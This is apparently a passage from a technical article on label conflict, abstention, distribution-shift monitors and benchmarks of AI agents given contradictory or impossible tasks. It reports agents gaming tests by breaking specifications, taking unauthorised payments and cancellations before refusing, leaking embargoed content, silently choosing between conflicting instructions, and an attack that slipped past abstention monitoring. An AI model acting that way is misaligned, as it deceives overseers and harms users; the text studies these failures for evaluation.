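Their analysis of the sentence dataset also shows that the apparent main source of error depends on how an error is defined. When they counted departures from the consensus label as errors, the sentences looked like the main problem, with a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. When they counted only labels that the annotators later rejected themselves, the annotators looked like the main problem, with a standard deviation of 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. There were only four annotators, so the figures for variation between them are rough. Chew and colleagues also found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but they identified ambiguity from the pattern of labels, so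 that result is partly circular.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) also studied sentence pairs, and let people choose several labels if they were unsure. 83% of responses contained only one label, and much of the variation was between people who had each made a clear choice. The expense offices are an exaggerated version of this, since neither side hesitates at all.

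### Does the task lack a variable, or does it contradict itself?

In the expense example, each office is consistent, but the two disagree on every contested claim. The task lacked a variable identifying the office that sent each claim. Adding it to the system's input reduces the abstention rate under Chow's rule with d = 0.2 from 10% to zero.

Adding the office as a variable is a proper repair if the offices are entitled to their own rules, perhaps because they are in countries with different tax laws. But if the company wants one policy for everybody, the office isn't a legitimate reason to treat two claims differently, and the conflict remains. A system that knew the office would confidently pay a €45 taxi receipt from one and refuse an identical receipt from the other, without the abstentions that had warned of the contradiction.

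The auditor can't tell from the labels which situation the company is in. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which better guidelines or corrections can remove, from differences that arise because a task calls for people's own beliefs and experience. The two offices' decisions on expense claims can both hold until someone requires a single rule, so the auditor has to ask whoever sets the policy.

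A successful variable may also be merely correlated with the one the clerks use. If one office handles mostly French receipts, adding the receipt's language would remove many of the abstentions, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that clerks base their decisions on language. Testing many variables also makes a chance match more likely. Out of 20 irrelevant variables, about one should pass a test at the usual 5% level. The company should therefore confirm any match on new claims and then ask the clerks whether they use that information.

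### Conflicting preferences in reward models

The same problem affects chatbots. Developers commonly show people two responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give each response a score u. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

P(a over b) = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾).

If half the raters strongly prefer response a and the other half strongly prefer response b, the model gives both the same score, as it would for two responses that nobody could tell apart. Unlike the expense system, the model can't abstain, so the conflict produces no refusals to count.

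Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the ratings but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that with hidden context, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the grant information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and nothing to the rest, while other content is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information is worth more on average (2 against 1), but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

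Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance for each. They then calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² near 1 means the response itself explains most of the variation in scores, while a low r² suggests that something is missing. The variance within responses won't necessarily shrink as the data grow, so the method is meant to detect hidden context rather than a shortage of examples.

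Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop is convincing, but the researchers could see it only because they knew which instructions each rater had received. A single r² is much harder to interpret, because a second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, the same figure that the first gave for the combined data. They also count a rater's random errors as hidden context, so a low r² could come from either conflicting instructions or carelessness.

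The conflict affected how the reward models handled jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. With the second version of the method, judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range lowered the rate from 32% to 13%, because this gave low scores to responses that the two groups of raters would score very differently.

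Careful raters can also produce contradictory labels when their preferences are combined. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can match them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A developer who requires the majority's preferred response in each pair to have the higher score has therefore set a contradictory task. Standard training gives all three responses the same score, since each has the same Borda count.

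*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if every ranking is equally likely, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real raters share many opinions, so cycles should be less common in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking language models, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. That count comes from searching every combination of three measures from a list of six, so it shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't show that a typical comparison has one.

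A developer needs to know who made each comparison to tell whether a cycle comes from careless raters or from consistent raters who disagree. Careless raters will contradict themselves when they see the same pairs again, while each person in the three-person example would give the same answers as before.

Even this test can mislead, because one rater may switch between several consistent views. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines language models that seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A over repeated comparisons. It shows that a mixture of consistent rankings can produce these cycles, and that a statistical model can recover the separate rankings. A clerk who reverses half of their decisions on a second look may therefore be switching between consistent standards rather than deciding at random. They might be generous at the start of the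 month and strict once the budget is nearly gone, in which case the data lacks a relevant variable, the date.

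## What happens to abstention when the environment changes?

So far, the expense company's claims have come from the same mix, and each office has kept to its own rule. Over a year, either could change. The company might open a branch abroad and receive different claims. This would be covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Or its finance director might rewrite the policy. This would be concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. A system's abstention rate can respond to covariate shift, but it can't respond to concept shift until new labels arrive.

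### A rise from 4% to 30%

Suppose the company freezes its selector in January, when it declines 4% of claims, and in July the same selector declines 30%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give an inequality that limits how far such a rate can rise. If a_old and a_new are the two abstention rates, then

a_new ≤ a_old + TV(old, new),

where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. The inputs that the selector declines are one such set, so their share can't grow by more than the distance. Here the distance must be at least 0.30 − 0.04, or 0.26. To turn January's mix of claims into July's, somebody would have to replace at least 26% of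 them.

Both rates come from samples, so the auditor has to allow for chance. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about one percentage point with 10,000 claims in each month, and about ten points with 100 claims in each.

The auditor can use a second inequality from the same paper to help locate the change. Together, the kinds of claim that are at most Λ times as common as before can account for abstentions on at most Λ × a_old of the new claims, which is 8% when Λ = 2. At least 22 of the 30 percentage points must then come from kinds of claim whose share has more than doubled, so the auditor can start by looking for those.

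None of this is evidence about the labels. The extra abstentions could come from a type of receipt the system has never seen, from a bug that blanks the amounts before the claims reach the selector, or from a surge in the taxi receipts on which the two offices have always disagreed. In that last case the contradiction is real, but it is neither new nor worse than it was in January. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a similar example, in which the relation between inputs and labels stays the same but the new data contain more intrinsically uncertain cases.

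The inequality holds only while the selector is fixed, so it does not apply if the company keeps resetting the threshold to hold abstention at 4%.

### When the rule changes and the claims do not

A frozen selector that uses only inputs treats identical claims the same way, even if the policy that applies to them changes. If the mix of claims stays the same, the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions is zero, so the abstention rate can't change, apart from sampling error.

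Suppose the two offices start out with the same rule, and the system predicts all 10,000 labels with probability 0.98. Under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2, it answers everything and makes about 200 errors. Then the second office reverses its rule for taxi receipts and hotel bills, which affects 500 of the claims. These claims look the same as before, so the system is still 98% confident and answers them all, even though the task is now contradictory. It gets about 490 of the 500 wrong, which raises its total to 680 errors, or 6.8%. The system will start to decline the 1,000 claims on which the offices now differ only after the company retrains it on the new labels.

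Methods that work without new labels usually assume that the correct answer for each input hasn't changed. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct rule is the same before and after the shift. Their example is software that looks for illegal images. US law defines these by the content of the image alone, so the right answer for each image stays fixed unless the law changes. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) offers a certificate for selective risk on new, unlabelled inputs, and it too assumes that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. After the second office's reversal, such a certificate could still indicate an error rate of about 2%.

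The company therefore needs some fresh labels, including labels for claims that the system answered.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Abstention can also stay low when the inputs do change. For example, a new office in Tokyo might send in hotel bills in yen. Each claim's record states the currency, but every training example was in euros, so the model never learned to use that field. It would treat a bill for ¥9,000, about €50, like one for €9,000 and confidently refuse it.

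Rabanser and Papernot found the same problem in experiments. They sheared, rotated and moved their synthetic crescents, and also tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital system absent from its training data. The larger the shift, the further the classifiers fell behind an oracle with the same coverage. The classifiers became "over-confidently wrong", and their confidence scores no longer identified the easy cases.

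Confidence can also remain high when the input contains less information. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos using a third of the usual frames, and its confidence shifted only modestly.

*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared image datasets with varying amounts of distortion and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many labels. On datasets where the model gave the true label less probability, its entropy was higher on average. So confidence often falls when a model gets worse, but this tendency across datasets can't protect the company from the hotel bills in yen.

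### Rejectron

A selector has a better chance of catching such cases if it can examine the new claims as a batch before deciding which to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does this. It takes n labelled training examples, n new cases without labels, a family of candidate rules and a tolerance ε:

1. Choose the rule h that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.
2. Find another rule c in the family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new cases as possible.
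3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the new cases, stop.
4. Otherwise, decline every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the new cases, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds.

The method works if one rule in the family is exactly right, because that rule fits the training examples and is therefore always a candidate for c. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new cases, the right rule would disagree with h on all those cases, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect classifier, Rejectron allows small disagreements between rules and declines to answer in a region only when a rival rule would change many answers.

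The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron wrongly answers at most 2ε\* of the new cases and declines at most ε\* of cases like the old ones, where

ε\* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and it equals 1 for rules with a single spending limit. With δ = 0.05, ε\* is about 9.4% for 10,000 examples of each kind and 1.1% for a million of each.

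The guarantee does not limit abstention on the new cases. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no such limit is possible in general, because the old and new inputs may be very different. But the total variation inequality still applies. If Rejectron declined 30% of the new claims and ε\* was 1.1%, the distance between old and new claims would be at least about 0.29.

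That inference is weaker when no rule is exactly right. Suppose the best rule has an error rate of η on both the old and the new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families of rules, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate on new cases plus its abstention rate on old ones is below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this minimum is 5%. When the two offices conflict, η is 6.8% and the minimum is 9.2%. These figures describe the worst case and don't predict the rates for the expense claims. But they imply that a system guarding against every possible shift may have to decline more of the familiar cases just because the labels are noisy or contradictory.

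Rejectron's guarantee for this situation also grows with √η, but it is much looser. Even with unlimited data and η at 2%, it allows the algorithm to decline up to 80% of the old cases. The operator also has to know η in advance.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improve on this by going back to Chow's fixed cost d for each abstention. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses the abstentions that minimise the highest cost any of those rules could imply. If one of the rules is right, the expected cost per new case is at most

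d × TV(old, new) + 2v log₂(3n)/n.

For a distance of 0.26, a cost of 0.2, a single spending limit and 10,000 examples, that comes to about 0.055, of which 0.052 is due to the change in the claims. The second term shrinks much faster than Rejectron's ε\* because the method doesn't have to limit abstention on old cases separately.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested their approach on handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, with 7,000 examples of each, and put together two new collections. Half of each collection was more lower-case letters. The rest of the first collection was capitals. For the rest of the second, a simulated attacker found one image of each letter that a classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it, slightly changing a single pixel in each copy.

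They also ran SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's selective network, which had learned only from the original letters.

| Test images | Abstention rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Collection with capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Collection with the attacker's copies | 24.0% | 76.8% |

The capitals raised the abstention rate by 25 percentage points, but the attacker's copies raised it by only three. An auditor could infer from the three-point rise only that the total variation distance was at least 0.03, when it was about 0.5 or more. The 76.8% error rate probably describes the attacker's copies alone. It can't apply to the whole collection, because SelectiveNet reads half of the letters in it almost perfectly. Either way, an operator watching only the abstention rate would hardly have noticed the attack.

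Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, so a selector that considers one image at a time is unlikely to decline it. Thousands of nearly identical copies are suspicious only as a group. The simplest version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, much as BCOPS does for each class, and declines those it can clearly identify as new. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on both collections and declined few of the original letters. But it would miss a change in the rules because it doesn't use labels to choose what to decline.

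*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron to test for input changes that damage a model's predictions, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn sequences of actions by imitation.

### Conformal test martingales

Once labels do arrive, the company will want to detect a change of rule as early as possible. A conformal test martingale does this by placing a series of bets that the data have changed. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeats three steps for each labelled case:

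1. Choose a value of ε from −1, 0 and 1, using only the earlier results.
2. Score how badly the new label fits the model's prediction, as in conformal prediction, and calculate p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
3. Multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so every bet is fair, with an average multiplier of 1. If the labels start to fit badly, low values of p become common, and a bettor who chooses ε = −1 tends to gain. With that choice, a p of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and a p of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55.

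Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If nothing has changed, the probability that the money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 times the starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off by mistake, however long the company runs it.

The speed of detection depends heavily on the type of bet. When the second office reverses its rule, the share of badly fitting labels rises from 2% to 6.8%. The formula above, with the best constant ε (fractions allowed), would need roughly 1,500 labelled claims to multiply the money by 100. A bet that paid out only on the lowest 2% of p-values could do it in about 130 claims, but to choose that bet, the company would have to know roughly what kind of change to expect.

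Evidence of a shift can also fade over time. The method ranks each new score among all earlier ones, so scores from after the shift gradually fill the pool and start to look normal. To avoid this, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) compares every new score with a fixed set of old ones and adds a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also reuses a fixed set, but it checks the false-alarm rate by experiment and does not prove that the 1/c limit still holds. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that a model that keeps adapting can make the monitor's scores depend on one another, which undermines the exchangeability assumption.

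An alarm from a single martingale doesn't show what changed. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates two kinds of change, using 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order. A martingale that could detect any change grew by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. One that tested only for changes in how often each digit appeared grew even more, while one that tested only for changes in how each digit looked grew by a factor of about 10¹⁰.

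Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean that the inputs with a given label have changed, for example because people have started to write zeros differently. An auditor should not read an alarm for this kind of shift as evidence that the rule for assigning labels has changed.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales together as monitors to tell covariate shift from concept shift. The input monitor ignores labels and checks whether new cases are unusually far from their nearest neighbours. The main monitor checks how well the model predicts the labels. If the input monitor detects a change, the main monitor starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, using a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the weights have failed to account for the change.

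| Change in inputs detected? | Alarm from main monitor? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No detectable change |
| Yes | No | Mild covariate shift |
| Yes | Yes | Extreme covariate shift |
| No | Yes | Concept shift |

The last row describes the second office's reversal, in which the claims look the same but the labels stop matching the predictions. This mismatch is the best evidence so far that a rule has changed, but it doesn't show that the two offices' rules now contradict each other, because both offices could have adopted the same new policy on the same day. To find out, the company would still need clerks from both offices to relabel some of the claims.

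The third row is less reliable because both monitors would also react if the weights were inaccurate, or if the second office reversed its rule in the same month that the Tokyo office opened. If the rule was reversed, the table would give the wrong diagnosis. The fourth row can be wrong too, because the input monitor may have missed a small change in the claims.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on an American survey of medical spending. In one test, they introduced a harmless change in the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before, but an ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH adapted to the change and raised no alarm. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, they changed the brightness. WATCH raised no alarm at the mildest level or at an intermediate one, but it raised an alarm when the change was severe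 and affected 70% of the images.

They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift at a false-alarm probability of 1%. The alternative in the last column tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
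| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH detected changes at least three times as fast as tracking misses did, but no faster than an ordinary martingale. Its advantage is that it avoids needless alarms and suggests a cause. In the medical data, the two monitors gave the expected pattern for a harmless covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. Those results are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would give the wrong diagnosis.

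*What Changed?* (2026) proposes a competing method and independently reimplements WATCH. On a standard test with abrupt rule changes, WATCH detected them after 34 to 51 cases, much faster than methods that compare whole blocks of data.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption they call bag sufficiency, under which a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. An office that refused any claim arriving straight after two expensive ones would violate this. In their three-observation counterexample, each p-value is uniform on its own but two of them depend on each other, so the proof of the 1/c limit fails. They found the gap while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The assumption holds automatically in the setting that WATCH tests, where cases are independent and only the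 inputs shift, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A martingale raises an alarm and leaves the response to the operator. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the prediction sets instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate of ordinary conformal prediction with an internal level αₜ, which changes after every case:

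αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes later sets larger. With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the first few steps might look like this:

| Case | Level before | Result | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
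| 1 | 0.1000 | miss | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | miss | 0.0910 |
| 3 | 0.0910 | hit | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | hit | 0.0920 |

Nine hits offset one miss, so the level stays steady when exactly 10% of the sets miss. A larger step size makes the method respond faster but makes the level less stable.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

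With the numbers above, that is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The result requires no assumptions about the data. If the level falls below zero, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If the level rises above one, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls again. The guarantee alone would therefore allow a useless system that returned every label in nine cases out of ten and no labels in the tenth.

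In practice, the method gave much more sensible results. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of its 90% target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. They displayed four stocks on which the ordinary method clearly failed, but the adaptive method worked well on all 12 they examined. They also predicted votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties, taking the counties from east to west to imitate election night. Unlike the adaptive method, the ordinary one missed far too often when the results moved into a new time zone.

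Hitting the target could hide the rule change from the expense company. Suppose the company starts using the method just as the second office reverses its rule, with the target and the internal level both at 5%, and keeps its old calibration scores. Of those scores, 98% are 0.02 and the rest are 0.98, so the predictor returns one label when the level is above 0.02 and both labels when it is below. Single labels now miss 6.8% of the time, so the level falls by 0.00009 per claim on average and reaches 0.02 after about 330 claims, with a lot of random variation. It then fluctuates around 0.02, and the system returns both labels for about 26% of claims, which brings the miss rate back to 5%.

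An auditor who checked only the miss rate would see no problem. The abstention rate would eventually show that something had changed, but it would be misleading about where, because the system abstains on whatever claims arrive while the level is low, and the offices agree on 90% of those. The company should therefore log the internal level with every prediction. During the first few hundred claims, before the system abstains on any, a falling level may be the only sign of trouble in the log, though it could mean that either the inputs or the rule has changed.

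The method also needs the true label after every prediction, which many systems never receive. Kasa and colleagues offer an alternative that enlarges the prediction sets when the model's entropy on new inputs is high. In their tests on distorted and unusual images, it usually brought set coverage closer to the target, though without a statistical guarantee. But entropy depends only on the model and its inputs, so the entropy and the prediction sets stay the same when the second office reverses its rule.

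## Do language models and AI agents stop when their instructions conflict?

The expense company's classifier receives only the two offices' decisions, not their rules, so it can't distinguish opposite rules from random decisions. An AI agent could read the rules. If one office's rule was to pay every taxi receipt under €50 and the other's was to reject them all, the agent could notice the conflict before handling any claims and name it when refusing the task. In the most direct test so far, however, agents refused fewer than half of the contradictory tasks they received.

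### Pairs of sound and contradictory tasks

That test is AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks, set in 42 simulated environments such as a file system, a shop and a travel service. In each pair, the sound version and the flawed one differ by a single change to the user's request, the data or the available tools. In one pair, the user wants a nonstop economy flight after 6 p.m. The agent must consider only flights with no stops in the sound version, and only flights with at least one stop in the flawed version. No flight can be nonstop and also have a stop, so this is a stricter contradiction than the same paper's example of the traveller and the flight from Paris.

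A program checks whether the agent took any of the task's critical actions. A language model, GPT-5.4, then reads the agent's final message and judges whether it refused or asked for clarification. Information-only tasks have no critical action, so their results depend only on the judge's verdict. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 196 of 200 responses. An agent gets a pair right only if it carries out the sound version and refuses the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

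Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, which got an average of 45.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Across all models, agents carried out 80.6% of the sound tasks but refused only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

Of the benchmark's eight kinds of flaw, contradictory requests were the second hardest for agents. Agents carried out 90% of the sound versions of these tasks and refused 41% of the contradictory ones. They handled both versions correctly in 33% of pairs, compared with 67% when the flaw was a missing tool and 28% when two pieces of evidence disagreed, which was the hardest kind.

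| Model | Pairs right, all flaws | Pairs right, contradictory requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 14.6% |

Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 43.5% on contradictory requests, GPT-5.4 scored 18.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.6%. The benchmark has only 32 contradictory pairs, so each one is worth about three percentage points and small gaps between models mean little. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

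Skill at carrying out tasks didn't help agents recognise when to stop. For a given model, success on the sound version of a pair was slightly negatively correlated with success on the flawed version, at about −0.10 on average.

The refusal rate also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 79.0% of the flawed tasks with Anthropic's own software and 92.2% with another program, OpenClaw. With OpenClaw, it also carried out fewer of the sound tasks, 69.5% instead of 76.1%. If an agent refuses more often after a company changes this software, the tasks might not have become worse.

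### Silent halts and late refusals

Agents responded to the flawed tasks in four ways:

| Critical action taken? | Did the final message refuse or ask? | Share of flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No (silent halt) | 17.8% |
| Yes, or the agent gave the information requested | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes (late refusal) | 2.6% |

Silent halts can occur only on tasks that require the agent to change something, which make up about half of the benchmark. Agents must therefore have halted silently on roughly a third of the flawed tasks of that type. Most cases in which an agent simply went ahead must have come from the other half, where it gave the user information it should have questioned.

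A silent halt does no immediate damage, but it gives the operator nothing to act on. The benchmark doesn't count silent halts as refusals, which substantially lowers some models' scores. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, halted silently on 37.6% of the flawed tasks. It got 33.5% of pairs right under the benchmark's rules, but would have got 57.6% right if silent halts had counted as refusals.

Late refusals are rarer and more dangerous. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying such payments was missing. On flawed tasks that asked for a change, GPT-5.1 refused late about 10% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 9%. A count based only on final messages would include these cases as refusals, so an auditor also needs the record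 of tool calls.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

Some agents may carry on because nobody has given them a clear way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this with programming tasks. Each task has a written specification and automatic tests for the finished code. The researchers changed the tests to conflict with the specification. In one version, a single test expects the wrong result. In the other, a duplicate test contradicts the original, so a function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

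An agent can pass these tests only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it did so. To make sure the changed tests were impossible on the larger tasks, the researchers discarded any that passed with the original correct solution or with the code left unchanged.

Under the main instructions, agents had to follow the specification and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. The task is therefore possible by the strict definition, because the agent can report the bad test and leave it failing. But under the loosest instructions, agents had to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, so the task was contradictory.

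Stricter wording greatly reduced violations on short programming problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 violated the specification on 92% of these problems under looser instructions and on 1% under the strictest ones. OpenAI's o3 model fell less, from above 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less for tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software projects. GPT-5 violated the specification on 66% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests under looser instructions and on 54% under strict ones. When a single test was wrong, it did so on 76% even with the strict instructions.

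In these experiments the agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, and they received feedback each time their code failed. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents that found an error in the task the option to end the run immediately by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's violation rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 started at a similar rate, about 50%, but improved much less. Performance on the original, sound tasks fell only slightly.

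So the same models could produce very different logs on the same tasks. If the expense company's agent could only answer "pay" or "refuse" to each claim, a lack of complaints about the rules would not be evidence that they were consistent. When an agent violates the specification to pass bad tests, the log shows a finished task with every test passed.

All the models in that experiment came out in 2025 or earlier, but more recent models have also ignored an explicit option to stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could solve and removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human annotators checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. The instructions in these tasks don't conflict, but the agent should still stop because it lacks the tools it needs.

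The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to reply with a stop signal if they lacked a necessary tool. GPT-5.5 still went ahead on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did so on 73.9%. Going ahead used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as stopping early.

Having one model plan the task and another carry it out reduced these errors. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning forces a model to list the capabilities it needs before it calls any tool. Their headline comparison, a fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, is weaker evidence for this. They describe it as an average, but the two figures match those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and with GPT-5.5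 as its planner, so part of the improvement may be due to GPT-5.5. A planner that stopped too readily would also score well on impossible tasks, so an operator would want to know how often the same pair of models refused feasible ones.

### Following one instruction and ignoring the other

An agent can also resolve a conflict by following one instruction without telling anyone. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied this in *Position, Role or Label?*, using 1,080 scenarios that Claude Opus 5 agents wrote from a guide. Each scenario had up to five incompatible instructions, such as five different ways of capitalising a field name. The instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a note saved from an earlier session. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its source and its place in the conversation. They collected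 nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model and its settings. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions also flagged the conflict or hedged. That figure comes from a keyword search, which could miss unusual wording. It isn't a refusal rate, because it leaves out replies that followed neither instruction, including any that stopped to ask.

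A model that doesn't point out a conflict between its instructions isn't always making a mistake. Developers often train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and a model that does so can settle the conflict without asking anyone. But the models did not follow this ranking consistently. When an operator's instruction came first and conflicted with a later one, every version of Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the later instruction most of the time.

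If the expense company put both offices' rules into one message to an agent built on one of these models, the agent would probably decide most of the contested claims by whichever rule came first. Its decisions would look like those of the classifier in the 900/100 split, which applied the larger office's rule to everyone and never abstained.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

A model that answers an impossible question may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed the problem and answered anyway. There is evidence that the second happens. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agent could discover some flaws only while working, for example in a file it opened. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent. That alone doesn't prove that the model understood the information, but sometimes the model mentioned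 the problem itself. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, and then reproduced the protected content.

The gap is easier to see in models that write out their reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions, including many that a model should decline to answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

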